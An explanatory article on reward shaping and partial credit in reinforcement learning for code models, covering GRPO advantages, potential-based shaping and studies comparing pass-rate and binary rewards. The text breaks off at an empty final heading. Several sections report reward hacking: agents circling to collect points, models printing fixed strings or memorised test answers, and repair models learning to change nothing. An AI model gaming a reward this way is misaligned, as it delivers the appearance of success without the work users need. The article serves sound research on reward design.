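# Reward shaping and partial credit in reinforcement learning with automatic checkers

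## Automatic checkers, sparse rewards and the theory of reward shaping

Reinforcement learning is a family of methods that train a system by trial and error. The system attempts a task, receives a number that rates the result, and becomes more likely to repeat whatever rated well. Developers of language models use it heavily on tasks whose results can be judged by a program called a checker, though papers often call it a verifier. For a mathematics problem, the checker may compare the model's final answer with a stored one. For a programming problem, it runs the model's code on unit tests, which are small cases with known correct results. Researchers call this approach reinforcement learning with verifiable rewards.

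The simplest reward a checker can supply is binary, with 1 for output that passes the whole check and 0 otherwise. On a hard task, every attempt may score 0, which leaves the model with no successes to learn from. Developers often respond with partial credit, a reward between zero and full marks for output that meets some of the requirements. Partial credit is a form of reward shaping, which means adding terms to a reward or regrading it to speed up learning. A model trained on an altered reward may get better at earning that reward without getting better at the task. A theorem from 1999 identifies the additions that avoid this risk, but it does not cover partial credit for a finished program.

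### From task to update

One round of training runs as follows.

1. The training software draws a task from a pool.
2. The policy, which is the model in training seen as a probability distribution over outputs, produces several complete attempts. Each attempt is a rollout, and the attempts at one task form a rollout group.
3. The checker examines each rollout and reports, for example, which unit tests the program passed.
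4. A formula turns the report into a reward, the number that training tries to increase.
5. The algorithm compares each reward with a baseline. The result is the rollout's advantage: positive if the rollout did better than the baseline, negative if it did worse.
6. The algorithm changes the model's parameters so that the tokens (word fragments) of rollouts with positive advantage become more likely, and those of rollouts with negative advantage less likely. The next round starts from the changed policy.

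In *Exploring Pass-Rate Reward in Reinforcement Learning for Code Generation*, Li, Liu and colleagues (2026) used 64 problems per update with 16 rollouts each, so the checker had to run 1,024 programs for every update. They compared two ways of carrying out step 4, a binary reward and a pass-rate reward. The binary reward is 1 if a program passes all K of a problem's tests and 0 otherwise. The pass-rate reward is the fraction of the K tests that the program passes.

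For step 5, many developers now use group relative policy optimization (GRPO), an algorithm that *DeepSeekMath* (2024) introduced. Its baseline is the average reward of the rollout group. With rewards r₁ to r_G for the G rollouts in a group, the advantage of rollout i is

A_i = (r_i − mean of the group's rewards) / (standard deviation of the group's rewards)

In step 6, the algorithm multiplies this advantage by the ratio of each token's new probability to its old one, and clips the ratio to a narrow range around 1 so that a single batch cannot change the policy too much.

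Suppose a policy writes four programs for a problem with ten tests, and the programs pass eight, two, two and none.

| Program | Tests passed | Binary reward | Advantage | Pass-rate reward | Advantage |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 8 | 0 | 0 | 0.8 | 1.67 |
| 2 | 2 | 0 | 0 | 0.2 | −0.33 |
| 3 | 2 | 0 | 0 | 0.2 | −0.33 |
| 4 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 | −1.00 |

Under binary reward, all four programs score 0, so the mean and standard deviation are both 0 and no program is favoured. To avoid dividing by zero, implementations either set the advantages to zero or add a small constant to the denominator. Under pass rates, the mean and standard deviation are both 0.3. The first program gets a large positive advantage. Programs 2 and 3 get negative advantages even though each passes two tests, because each program's score is compared with the group mean.

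Dividing by the standard deviation can make the update favour one extra passed test as strongly as a full solution. If one program in a group of four passes three of the ten tests and the others pass two, the advantages are about 1.73 for the first and −0.58 for the rest. The advantages are exactly the same if one program passes all ten tests and the others pass none. *To Critic Or Not To Critic* (Wei, Pu and colleagues, 2026) warns that the division can give too much weight to uninformative groups, especially when rewards are continuous. A variant called Dr. GRPO omits the division, so the best programs in the two groups receive advantages of 0.075 and 0.75 respectively.

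### When every rollout earns the same

If a policy solves a task with probability p, all G rollouts in a group receive the same binary reward with probability p^G + (1−p)^G. In a group of eight, this almost never happens when the policy solves the task half the time, but it happens about 66% of the time at a 5% success rate and about 92% of the time at 1%. Doubling the group to sixteen only lowers the last figure to 85%.

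Groups of this kind are common. Koyluoglu (2026), in *Thompson-Sampled Curriculum for GRPO*, ran the small model Qwen3-1.7B eight times on each of 37,970 mathematics problems before any training. On 51.4% of the problems, the model was right either every time or never. With uniform sampling from that pool, about half of the generated answers would belong to groups that change no parameter. These groups also weaken the update from the other groups. *Selective Rollout* (2026) explains that a rollout with zero advantage adds nothing to the gradient (the direction in which training moves the parameters) but still counts in the average over the batch. In its experiments, about 40% of the batch had zero advantage. Stopping some groups early cut that share to about 28%, and the size of the gradient grew by a factor of 1.16.

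Some of the remedies do not change the reward. Developers can filter out problems that are too easy or too hard before training, but the filter becomes outdated as the model improves. The algorithm DAPO discards uniform groups after generation and samples more until the batch is full, which wastes the compute used to generate the discarded rollouts. Koyluoglu's method predicts before generation which problems will give mixed results. On the mathematics task, DAPO needed 2.1 times as many rollouts as this method to reach the same accuracy. On a programming task with an all-tests-or-nothing reward, the predictive method matched the best accuracy of uniform sampling with 63% of the rollouts.

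Training for longer also helps, because practice on some tasks can make others solvable. Koyluoglu cites a training run for search agents in which about 20% of the distinct queries went from uniform to mixed results. But choosing problems well cannot produce a gradient on a problem that the policy never solves. For the policy to learn from such a problem before its first success, something other than the selection has to change, and the reward is the obvious candidate.

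### Critics and group baselines

The older algorithm PPO (proximal policy optimization) uses a critic's predictions as its baseline instead of a group average. The critic is a second network trained to predict the eventual reward from any point in an attempt. Because it makes a prediction at every token, PPO can give different tokens of one rollout different advantages. GRPO gives them all the same advantage, so it reinforces or discourages a sound opening together with the mistake that ruined the program.

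*DeepSeekMath* dropped the critic because it is typically about as large as the policy, takes up comparable memory and computation, and is hard to train when the only score arrives at the last token. Whether dropping it is worthwhile depends on batch size, according to a comparison by Wei and colleagues of more than 1,200 training runs, 96 of them with language models. PPO generally led when each update used few rollouts, and GRPO caught up as batches grew. In mathematics, once batches reached about a thousand rollouts, GRPO overtook the PPO variant that relied most on its critic. On long command-line tasks, it drew level only at 2,048 rollouts, the largest batch in the comparison.

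Critics have also improved. Qi, Zhou and Lee (2026), in *Best Practice Critic Optimization*, describe a recipe that matches or exceeds a group-based baseline on mathematical reasoning with a single rollout per problem. It is less clear how well critics estimate value partway through a response. *Rethinking Critic Learning in PPO* (2026) finds that PPO critics distinguish between whole responses but fail to track changes in value within one response, which is where they should improve on a group average.

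A critic helps little on a task that the policy never solves. Once the critic has learned to predict 0 for that task, a binary reward of 0 matches its prediction, and the advantage is again close to 0. The reward provides too little signal, whichever baseline the algorithm uses.

### Finer scores, earlier scores

A reward is dense when it often gives different scores to different unsuccessful attempts. Developers can make a reward denser by grading the finished output more finely or by scoring the attempt while it is under way.

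The pass-rate reward grades more finely, but it arrives only once, at the end of each rollout, and GRPO still gives every token in the rollout the same advantage. The reward can show that program 1 beat program 4, but not which lines made the difference. Li and colleagues found that such rewards are denser but did not reliably improve final performance.

*DeepSeekMath* also tested process supervision, which gives scores during the attempt. A trained model scored each reasoning step of each rollout. The algorithm normalised these scores across the group, then set each token's advantage to the sum of the normalised scores for all steps ending at or after that token. A good late step therefore raises the advantage of all earlier tokens, while a bad early step does not count against the tokens that follow. The drawbacks are that the method needs a way to judge unfinished work and that each attempt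 has many places to collect reward.

### Rewards for going in circles

The danger in that second point was known long before language models. Randløv and Alstrøm (1998), in *Learning to Drive a Bicycle Using Reinforcement Learning and Shaping*, trained a simulated rider to balance and steer to a goal at the same time. In their first experiments they rewarded it for driving towards the goal and did not penalise it for driving away. The rider circled the starting point with a radius of 20 to 50 metres, because it could collect reward on the part of each circle that led towards the goal and then turn back without being penalised.

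The lecture slides *Policy invariance under reward transformations* (Klassen, 2016) use a small example to show how an added reward can discourage reaching the goal. A rider on a short track loses 1 point per step and gets 100 for reaching the goal at the right-hand end. To speed up learning, a designer adds 3 points for every step to the right. Each step to the right then earns a net 2 points and each step back loses 1, so every round trip gains 1 point. If later rewards are not discounted, a rider that shuttles back and forth forever earns more than one that finishes.

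OpenAI's *Faulty reward functions in the wild* (2016) describes a similar case in the boat-racing game CoastRunners. Players are meant to finish the race quickly, but the game awards points for hitting targets along the route. OpenAI's researchers assumed that the score would reflect good racing. Their agent found a lagoon where it could turn in a large circle and knock over three targets each time they reappeared. It caught fire, hit other boats and never needed to finish, but its average score was 20 percent higher than that of human players. DeepMind (2020) treats the points for targets as a shaping reward that changed which behaviour was optimal, although nobody at OpenAI had added them as a training aid.

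Such behaviour is called reward hacking, which means earning more reward without doing better at the intended task. *Reward Hacking in the Era of Large Models* (2026) defines it somewhat more strictly, as maximising a proxy reward while degrading or bypassing the intended objective. It traces the problem to Goodhart's Law, the observation that an imperfect measure becomes unreliable under strong pressure to optimise it. With a binary reward, hacking requires a false positive, in which the checker accepts a wrong output. (In a false negative, the checker rejects a correct output, and the policy misses reward it should have received.) Partial credit makes hacking possible without a false positive, because a policy can collect points for work that the checker correctly reports as incomplete.

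### Potential-based shaping

The bicycle reward can be fixed by subtracting as much for moving away from the goal as it adds for moving closer. Ng, Harada and Russell (1999) turned this idea into a theorem in *Policy Invariance Under Reward Transformations*. The theorem is about Markov decision processes, the standard model of reinforcement learning, in which an agent in a state s takes an action, moves to a new state s′ and receives a reward. For a language model, the state is the text so far and the action is the next token. Each step of delay multiplies a reward by a discount factor γ, between 0 and 1. An optimal policy has the highest expected total of discounted rewards.

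Now choose any function Φ that assigns a number to each state. This is the potential, and a designer would normally make it higher for states that look closer to success. To the reward for each step, add

F(s, s′) = γΦ(s′) − Φ(s)

The theorem is that every optimal policy for the shaped task is also optimal for the original one, and the other way round. A telescoping sum shows why. Over an attempt that passes through states s₀, s₁, …, s_N, the discounted additions come to

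[γΦ(s₁) − Φ(s₀)] + [γ²Φ(s₂) − γΦ(s₁)] + … + [γ^N Φ(s_N) − γ^(N−1) Φ(s_(N−1))] = γ^N Φ(s_N) − Φ(s₀)

Each intermediate potential is added once and subtracted once, so only the first and last remain. The agent cannot influence Φ(s₀), because it has not yet acted. If Φ(s_N) is 0, shaping therefore changes the total reward of every attempt from the same start by the same amount, and the ranking of policies does not change. On Klassen's track, a potential that rises by 3 with each step to the right changes the total reward for the round trip from positive to −2, the same as without shaping.

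Klassen also gives the proof for single decisions. Let Q*(s, a) be the best total obtainable after taking action a in state s. The function Q*(s, a) − Φ(s) satisfies the equation that defines the best totals in the shaped task. Since Φ(s) is the same for every action available in s, the best action remains the best. The same identity holds for the totals of any policy, so a nearly optimal policy stays nearly optimal.

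The potential must be 0 wherever an attempt stops, including where it runs out of time. Otherwise, shaping can teach the agent to choose a worse outcome. *Reward Shaping in Episodic Reinforcement Learning* (Grześ, 2017) gives an example with two final states. One has a reward of 0 and a potential of 1000, and the other has a reward of 100 and a potential of 10. From a start with potential 0, the shaped rewards are 1000γ and 100 + 10γ, so for any γ above 10/99 the agent learns to choose the state with no reward.

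The basic theorem also requires the γ in F to be the task's own discount factor. If γ is 1, every policy must eventually reach an end state after which there is no further reward. The theorem also assumes that the potential stays fixed. Bahrpeyma (2026), in *A Unified Framework for Dynamic Reward Shaping in Reinforcement Learning*, points out that the guidance in current systems often changes during training, so the classical guarantee does not automatically apply. Ng and colleagues also proved that, without further assumptions about the task, adding any other form of reward may make a worse policy optimal. One-time bonuses for reaching a milestone are an example. As *When LLM Reward Design Fails* (2026) notes, they stop an agent from collecting the same bonus endlessly but can still change which attempts score highest, while a bonus given at every step can favour needlessly long attempts.

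A potential helps most when it approximates the highest total reward still obtainable from each state. For a walker on a grid whose moves succeed 80% of the time, Klassen's slides use the negative of the distance to the goal divided by 0.8. Wiewiora (2003), in *Potential-Based Shaping and Q-Value Initialization are Equivalent*, showed that in Q-learning, which keeps a table of estimated total rewards, potential-based shaping has the same effect as starting the table at the potential. The designer thus supplies a first guess about which states are good, which the algorithm then corrects from experience.

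In GRPO, the guarantee can leave shaping with no effect on the advantages. All rollouts in a group start from the same prompt and so share Φ(s₀). If γ is 1, the final potential is 0 and the algorithm sums the reward over the whole rollout, shaping changes every reward in the group by the same constant. Subtracting the group mean removes that constant, so four failures still have an advantage of 0. A shaped total that separates the failures must have broken one of the theorem's conditions. Developers who borrow the form of F for language models sometimes acknowledge this. *TACO* (2026), a method for training models that use tools, defines the potential by whether the model's answer at a given point is correct. It applies the term at the level of groups and whole rollouts, and it presents the theorem as an argument for soundness, not an end-to-end guarantee.

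### Partial credit for a finished program

The pass-rate reward equals the binary reward plus an extra term, which is the pass rate for a program that fails at least one test and 0 for a program that passes them all. This term is added at the end and depends on the final program, so it corresponds to Φ(s_N), which the theorem requires to be 0. A designer could satisfy the theorem by adding reward when tests begin to pass, subtracting it when they start to fail, and subtracting whatever remains at the end. A program that finished with eight of ten tests passing would then lose its 0.8 and end up with no partial credit.

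Using the fraction of tests passed as the reward can change which of two policies ranks higher. Suppose a problem has ten tests. Policy A always writes a program that passes eight, while policy B passes all ten half the time and only two otherwise. Under pass rates, A averages 0.8 and B averages (1 + 0.2)/2 = 0.6, so training favours A. Under a binary reward, which is 1 only if every test passes, A averages 0 and B averages 0.5. A user who needs working code would want B, because A's programs always fail two tests.

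The same reversal appears inside a single GRPO group. If one policy produces two programs in the style of A and both of B's outcomes, the pass rates are 0.8, 0.8, 1 and 0.2, and the advantages are about 0.33, 0.33, 1 and −1.67. Training then reinforces the two safe failures along with the full solution, and it penalizes only B's failed program, even though B's approach sometimes works. With binary reward, the full solution has an advantage of 1.73 and the other three programs have −0.58 each.

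If a policy that always passes every test is within reach, it is the best policy under both rewards, because it scores 1 and nothing can score higher. The two rewards may still rank all other policies differently, and training can settle on a policy like A if there is no easy path from it to a better one. Developers use partial credit mainly on problems where full success is rare, which is also where this difference in ranking can do the most harm. Adding a bonus w for passing every test to the pass rate leaves A at 0.8 and raises B to 0.6 + 0.5w, so B scores higher once w exceeds 0.4. The threshold depends on how often B succeeds. At a success rate of one in ten, B averages 0.28 + 0.1w, and the bonus would have to exceed 5.2.

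## Paying for each unit test passed

A pass-rate reward can favour a policy that never writes a program that passes every test over one that often does. How much this matters in training depends on the programs that models write. Developers of coding models disagreed about pass-rate rewards in 2025, and few published a comparison. In May 2026, Li and colleagues at Nanjing University compared pass-rate and binary rewards under matched conditions. Pass-rate rewards gave a denser signal and sometimes sped up early learning, but they did not reliably improve results by the end of training.

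### Why developers chose one or the other

Cui and colleagues used the pass rate as a reward in PRIME (2025), a training method designed mainly to derive scores for individual tokens from final results alone (see the survey *Reinforcement Learning for LLM Post-Training*, 2024). *Listwise Policy Optimization* (2026) later reused PRIME's programming problems and reward, arguing that a fraction gives a denser signal than a pass or fail. *Klear-Reasoner* (2025) gives a fuller argument. Models often write programs that are largely correct and fail only on corner cases, and a binary reward treats these as complete failures. Under the Klear-Reasoner reward, a program that passes 4 of 16 tests earns 0.25.

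Xiaomi's *MiMo* (2025) focuses more on hard problems, on which a model may never earn a binary reward. Its reward is based on the scoring of the International Olympiad in Informatics, a programming contest that splits each problem into subtasks worth separate points. Xiaomi's researchers had several models attempt each problem, then sorted the tests into difficulty levels by how many of the programs passed each one. They tried two ways of awarding points. The soft scheme divides a level's points equally among its tests, and a program earns points for each test it passes. The strict scheme awards a level's points only if the program passes every test in that level and in all easier ones.

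Luo, Tan and colleagues, from the Agentica project and the company Together AI, gave no partial credit when training DeepCoder-14B, released in April 2025. VentureBeat's *DeepCoder delivers top coding performance in efficient 14B open model* reports that the model earned a reward only if its program passed all the sampled tests within a time limit. The developers wanted to stop it from printing memorised answers to public tests, or handling simple edge cases without solving the problem. Either trick could earn some credit under a pass-rate reward. Bansal (2025), in *DeepCoder-14B*, adds that for problems with many tests the developers ran the 15 with the most complex inputs, which makes it harder to pass by luck.

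Some evidence supports their concern. *Agnostics* (2025) gave a reward of 0.2 for code that ran but produced a wrong answer, and its models learned to submit programs that printed a fixed string regardless of the problem. DeepCoder improved from 53.0% to 60.6% on the programming benchmark LiveCodeBench without partial credit, but this doesn't show whether it would have improved more with partial credit.

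### The controlled comparison

In separate runs, Li and colleagues rewarded either the fraction of tests passed or only a complete pass. They trained two reasoning models, DeepSeek-R1-Distill-Qwen-7B and Qwen3-4B, and one non-reasoning model, Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct. The problems came from LiveCodeBench and LeetCodeDataset, with 3,521 for training and 403 newer ones for testing. Each run lasted 768 updates, with 16 rollouts per problem. The researchers used each batch for a single update, so GRPO's clipping never took effect. They kept all other settings the same for both rewards.

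They also trained one of the models with a second algorithm, RLOO (REINFORCE leave-one-out). It subtracts the average reward of the other rollouts in the group from each rollout's reward, and does not divide the result by the standard deviation.

Their measure of success was pass@k, the probability that at least one of k programs passes every test. To estimate it, they sampled n = 16 programs per test problem, counted the number c that passed everything, and computed

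pass@k = 1 − C(n − c, k) / C(n, k)

where C(a, b) is the number of ways to choose b items from a. The fraction is the chance that k programs drawn from the sample are all failures. If 2 of the 16 programs are correct, pass@1 is 0.125, pass@4 is 1 − 1001/1820 = 0.45, and pass@16 is 1. Pass@1 measures how reliably a model solves problems, while pass@16 is closer to a count of the problems it can solve at all.

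The final scores, in percent over all the test problems, were as follows.

| Model and algorithm | Pass@1, binary | Pass@1, pass rate | Pass@16, binary | Pass@16, pass rate |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek-R1-Distill-Qwen-7B, GRPO | 40.6 | 40.9 | 57.6 | 55.6 |
| DeepSeek-R1-Distill-Qwen-7B, RLOO | 41.0 | 40.8 | 58.8 | 57.1 |
| Qwen3-4B, GRPO | 46.4 | 44.2 | 59.1 | 56.8 |
| Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct, GRPO | 22.9 | 22.8 | 30.5 | 28.8 |

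On pass@1, the pass-rate reward was ahead in one of the four rows, by 0.3 points, and behind by as much as 2.2. On pass@16, it was behind by about 2 points in every row. Two points is only eight test problems, so no single row is strong evidence. In the first row, the binary run solved 15 problems that the pass-rate run missed, and missed 8 that the pass-rate run solved. If each of those 23 problems were equally likely to go either way, a split at least this uneven would occur about one time in five. The agreement between rows is better evidence, although all four use the same test problems. Overall, the results give good reason to doubt that pass rates help, but weaker reason to think they do harm.

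With the DeepSeek model and GRPO, the pass-rate run was clearly ahead early in training, but its lead faded. The lead was much smaller under RLOO. Li and colleagues suggest that GRPO's division by the standard deviation amplifies the differences between partly successful programs while full solutions are scarce.

The model also learned to solve nearly the same problems with either reward. If a training problem counts as solved when at least one sampled program passes all its tests, the two GRPO runs with the DeepSeek model agreed on 97% of problems, with 2,650 solved by both and 774 by neither. The pass-rate run solved 45 of the 819 problems that the binary run failed, which are the ones partial credit is supposed to help with most, but it failed 52 that the binary run solved.

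Li and colleagues then tried two refinements with the same model and algorithm. The first, inspired by *MiMo*, gave harder tests more weight. Before training, they estimated each test's difficulty from programs written by three models, and divided each problem's tests into easy, medium and hard. This version reached 40.4% on pass@1 and 55.3% on pass@16, no better than plain pass rates. The second used pass rates for the first 256 updates and the binary reward for the remaining 512. It reached 40.6% and 57.8%, nearly identical to using the binary reward throughout.

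### Why the denser signal did not help

If a problem's tests tended to pass or fail together, pass rates would be nearly binary and there would be little to explain. Li and colleagues found that, among groups in which rewards differed, 77.5% had at least three distinct rewards and 47.2% of the rollouts scored strictly between 0 and 1. Since the signal was dense, they next examined the direction in which it moved the model.

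For this they took an early checkpoint from a pass-rate run and selected problems on which none of the 16 rollouts passed every test. These are the groups where a binary reward teaches nothing. They had a stronger model, DeepSeek-R1, write solutions, and kept the 392 problems for which it found one that passed all the tests. The solutions served only as reference points and never entered training. For each problem, the researchers made one small GRPO update from the failed rollouts,

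θ′ = θ + η Σ A_i ∇ log π_θ(y_i | x)

and measured the change in the log-probability of the correct solution,

Δ = log π_θ′(y_full | x) − log π_θ(y_full | x)

Here θ stands for the model's parameters, η for a small step size, x for the problem, A_i for the advantage of program y_i, and y_full for the correct solution. If Δ is positive, the update made the correct solution more likely.

The values of Δ clustered tightly around 0. With a binary reward, Δ would be exactly 0 for these groups, so rewarding pass rates did little better than no update. As a check, the researchers added a rewritten version of the correct solution to each group and gave it a reward of 1. Δ then rose noticeably under both rewards. This is unsurprising because the added program closely resembles the target, but it confirms that the probe can detect progress when there is some.

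For a small step, Δ is approximately η Σ A_i g_i, where g_i is the dot product of the log-probability gradients of program i and the correct solution. It measures how much making program i more likely also makes the correct solution more likely. GRPO's advantages add up to zero, so if g_i were the same for every program, Δ would be about zero however much the pass rates varied. The update makes the correct solution more likely only if the programs that pass more tests also tend to have a higher g_i.

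The contributions of individual rollouts often cancelled out. When Li and colleagues repeated the probe with one rollout at a time on 20 randomly chosen problems, many groups contained some rollouts whose updates made the correct solution more likely and others that made it less likely.

In one of their examples, the task is to replace each element of a matrix with the product of all the other elements, modulo 12345. One program multiplied all the elements and divided the product by each element in turn. Exact division requires the full product, which becomes an enormous integer on large inputs, so the program ran out of time. It still passed 84% of the tests and received a high advantage. Another program in the group took a more promising approach but contained a logical error and passed fewer tests. Training made the slow method more likely and the promising one less likely.

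To find out how common such cases are, the researchers had DeepSeek-R1 compare each failed program with the correct solution and identify its errors. They counted a program as helpful if it was close to the correct solution and a small patch could plausibly fix it. They counted it as harmful if it used a different core algorithm, relied on heuristics, overfitted to the tests, or was too slow. Both kinds appeared in 318 of the 392 groups. In 116 of those (36.5%), the best harmful program passed more tests than the best helpful one. In 225 of all 392 groups (57.4%), at least one harmful program had a positive advantage while at least one helpful program had a negative one.

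Those labels came from an AI judge whose prompt included each program's pass rate. Li and colleagues repeated the exercise with other prompts and with GPT-5.4 as a second judge. The first figure was fairly stable, staying between 28.8% and 37.4%. The second ranged from 21.5% to 57.5%, with the originally reported figure at the top of that range. With GPT-5.4 and the original prompt, it was 23.0%. Comparing every program to a single correct solution is also a problem, because a program with a different algorithm may be close to another correct solution.

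Even on the original labels, the best helpful program did at least as well as the best harmful one in nearly two thirds of the mixed groups, so pass rates give some information about which failed programs are worth reinforcing. The early lead under GRPO also suggests this, and testing a single update cannot rule out small gains that add up over many. But pass rates are a much less reliable guide than the spread of scores suggests.

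### Starting with pass rates and switching later

In *RL Grokking Recipe*, Sun, Cao and colleagues (2025) got far more from partial credit by using it only as a warm-up. Their benchmark, DELTA, includes puzzles based on Manufactoria, a 2010 Flash game about building factories that sort robots by the coloured tape they carry. The researchers invented a programming notation for the game and wrote new puzzles, so the solutions could not have been in the models' training data. In one family of puzzles, the factory must accept a robot only if its tape contains a given sequence of colours. Qwen3-4B-Instruct solved none of the test puzzles in this family, even with 128 attempts at each.

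Training with a binary reward produced no improvement because every rollout scored 0. Using the pass rate as the reward produced some improvement, but it levelled off after about 100 steps, with fewer than 0.01% of programs passing every test. The researchers then switched a model first trained on pass rates to the binary reward. The share of its programs that passed every test stayed below 1% for about 450 steps, then rose abruptly to nearly 100%.

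Binary training can work with a success rate below 1%. Each step used 48 puzzles with 16 rollouts each, or 768 programs. If 0.5% of them were correct, the algorithm would have about four full solutions to reinforce at every step. So the warm-up only had to make the first few solutions likely enough to appear, rather than teach the model to solve the puzzles.

The choice of problems most likely explains why the same schedule made no difference in the Nanjing study. All 742 training puzzles in the Manufactoria family require a similar strategy, so a success on one helps with the others. The Nanjing training set mixed thousands of problems that need different algorithms, and the models could already solve many of them. Sun and colleagues make the related point that in large mixed pools, a model rarely samples and solves the same hard problem repeatedly.

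Within DELTA, the warm-up also fell short on a harder family of Manufactoria puzzles, where the pass rate rose modestly and then stalled, and the model never wrote a fully correct program. For the colour-sequence puzzles, the researchers found an alternative to the warm-up. They trained the model on easier puzzles first and then on a related family about matching patterns, which led to near-complete mastery. An intermediate family of similar difficulty that treated the colours as binary digits did not help. This route therefore depends on finding the right intermediate family, whereas a pass-rate warm-up needs no extra puzzles.

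### Larger models and software repair

The Nanjing experiments covered models of 4 to 7 billion parameters that wrote each Python program in one go. Neither GRPO nor RLOO uses a critic, so the results provide little evidence about training in which a critic learns to assign credit for individual checks. Li and colleagues did not tune the training settings separately for each reward. They also approximated *MiMo*'s difficulty weights, because Xiaomi had not published all the details.

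In *Magistral* (Rastogi, Jiang and colleagues, 2025), Mistral's researchers compared the rewards on programming problems by training a larger model, with 24 billion parameters, for 250 steps with each. The pass-rate run discarded only a third as much data for lack of varied rewards, but it finished 2% lower on LiveCodeBench. The researchers suspected that partial rewards were reinforcing incorrect solutions and responding to minor differences between implementations. A 2% gap is weak evidence of harm, but it fits the Nanjing finding that pass-rate rewards do not reliably raise the final score.

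Plain pass rates did much worse in software repair. *CodeLift* (Xu, Zhu and colleagues, 2026) trained a 30-billion-parameter model to fix issues in real code repositories, which involves many rounds of reading, editing and testing. With plain pass rates as the reward, performance collapsed early in training. Most of a repository's tests already pass before the model changes anything, and are there to catch damage. Suppose 95 tests pass at the start and 5 others check the requested change. A model that does nothing scores 0.95, while one that passes two of the five new tests but breaks three old ones scores 0.94.

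Xu and colleagues measured the resulting bias. Among patches that changed any test result, the average penalty for breaking tests was 3.71 times the average reward for fixing them. Patches that left the pass rate unchanged received 58.3% of the positive advantages, so the model was learning to leave the code alone.

One remedy is to compute separate pass rates for the old and new tests and use their harmonic mean, which is 0 if either rate is 0. This prevented the collapse, but the model's pass@1 on the repair benchmark SWE-bench Verified was 34.5%, compared with 34.6% with a binary reward. Fixed difficulty weights led to another decline, but Xu and colleagues had more success with weights that change as the policy improves.

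*Cross-Benchmark Transfer from RL on Agentic Coding Tasks* (2026) describes a stricter way to avoid rewarding inaction. The reward is the fraction of requested checks the model satisfies, or 0 if any existing test fails. For example, a model that satisfies 3 of 12 requested checks and breaks no existing tests gets 0.25, while one that satisfies all 12 but breaks an existing test gets 0.

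## Giving harder unit tests more weight

A plain pass rate counts every test equally, so a program can earn most of the reward on tests that nearly any attempt would pass. The Nanjing study gave harder tests more weight, fixed the weights before training, and found no benefit. A few months earlier, Wang, Wu and colleagues (2026) had tried a different method in *VeRPO*, recalculating the weights from each rollout group and reducing the weight of any test whose pass rate was close to that of many others. Combined with a separate reward for passing the whole suite, the method beat a binary reward on every benchmark they tried. Their ablations, which removed one part at a time, suggest that reducing the weight of tests with similar pass rates was the main source of the gain.

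### How easy tests dominate the baseline

Let p_ij be 1 if program i passes test j and 0 otherwise, and let w_j be the weight of test j. The program's partial reward is a weighted sum:

R_i = Σ_j w_j p_ij

The plain pass rate is the case where each of K tests has weight 1/K. The average of p_ij over a rollout group is the test's pass rate, ρ_j, so the group baseline is

mean reward = Σ_j w_j ρ_j

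Subtracting it gives the advantage, before any division by the standard deviation:

A_i = Σ_j w_j (p_ij − ρ_j)

Passing a test with a pass rate of 0.1 adds 0.9w_j to the advantage, while passing one with a pass rate of 0.9 adds 0.1w_j. So even with equal weights, passing a harder test raises the advantage more. But easy tests can still outweigh hard ones if there are many more of them. Suppose 90 tests have a pass rate of 0.9 and ten have a pass rate of 0.1. The average program passes 82 tests. A program that passes five of the hard tests but fails 15 easy ones passes 80, so its advantage is negative. A program that passes every easy test and no hard ones passes 90, so training reinforces it.

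Wang and colleagues expect this bias to grow during training, because more tests become easy as the policy improves, until they dominate the suite.

Tests that every program passes, or that every program fails, have no effect on these advantages, because p_ij equals ρ_j for every program in the group. Xu and colleagues point out that giving a large weight to a test that no program passes cannot help distinguish the programs. The bias comes from tests that most programs pass but some fail.

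### Correcting for the number of similar tests

VeRPO first gives each test a difficulty weight, exp(−αρ_j). With α = 2, the value in the experiments, the weight falls from 1 for a test that no program passes to 0.14 for a test that every program passes. One hard test can therefore be worth at most 7.4 easy ones, which is too little if easy tests outnumber hard ones by more than that. So the method also divides by an estimate of how many tests have a similar pass rate:

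w_j = exp(−αρ_j) / (Σ_k exp(−(ρ_j − ρ_k)² / 2σ²) + ε)

The sum in the denominator is a kernel density estimate. Each test k adds nearly 1 if its pass rate is close to that of test j, and nearly 0 if the two rates are far apart. The kernel width σ determines what counts as close, and VeRPO sets it to half the standard deviation of the problem's pass rates. The constant ε only prevents division by zero.

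If m tests share a pass rate ρ and no other test has a similar pass rate, each gets a weight of about exp(−αρ)/m, so their total weight is about exp(−αρ) regardless of m. Adding fifty trivial tests to a suite therefore barely changes the reward a program can get from trivial tests.

Suppose a problem has eight tests with a pass rate of 0.9 and two with a pass rate of 0.1, and α = 1. The two clusters are five kernel widths apart, so they do not affect each other. Each easy test has a weight of 0.407/8 = 0.051, and each hard test has a weight of 0.905/2 = 0.452, about 8.9 times as much. The table compares two programs from the group and shows their advantages before any division by the standard deviation.

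| Program | Tests passed | Pass rate | Advantage | Weighted reward | Advantage |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 8 easy, 0 hard | 0.80 | 0.06 | 0.41 | −0.05 |
| B | 5 easy, 1 hard | 0.60 | −0.14 | 0.71 | 0.25 |

Training with plain pass rates reinforces A and discourages B, and the corrected weights reverse this. With difficulty weights alone, A would still score higher, at 3.25 against 2.94. Raising α to 2 would be enough for B to score higher here without the correction, but not if there were ten times as many easy tests, 80 in all, and B passed 50 of them.

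The formula doesn't guarantee that B is closer to a full solution. B may have the right algorithm and a small bug, or it may handle one difficult input as a special case. The weights only reflect a judgement that a rare success is more informative than a common one.

### Adding a reward for the whole suite

VeRPO also keeps a binary reward for passing every test, which prevents partial success from becoming the only goal. Wang and colleagues designed the combination for multi-turn training, in which the model writes a program, sees the test results and tries again until a program passes every test or the model runs out of turns.

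An attempt that succeeds after T turns earns γ^T, and one that never succeeds earns 0. With γ = 0.95, success on the first turn pays 0.95 and success on the fourth pays 0.81. Each turn also earns the weighted partial reward for the program written in that turn. The advantage for turn t of rollout i is

A_i,t = (whole-suite reward of rollout i − group mean) + β × (partial reward of turn t − mean over all turns in the group)

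The experiments used β = 1. As in Dr. GRPO, the method does not divide by the standard deviation.

In the ten-test example, a program that passes every test on the first turn earns a partial reward of 1.31 plus a whole-suite reward of 0.95, or 2.26 in total. A program that misses one hard test earns 0.86. The gap between them is 1.40, but it would be only 0.45 without the whole-suite reward.

The partial reward for one turn affects only the tokens of that turn, so the model cannot accumulate reward by revising the same program repeatedly. The drawback is that a rough first draft gets credit for making a better second draft possible only if the attempt eventually passes the whole suite.

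### Gains over binary reward

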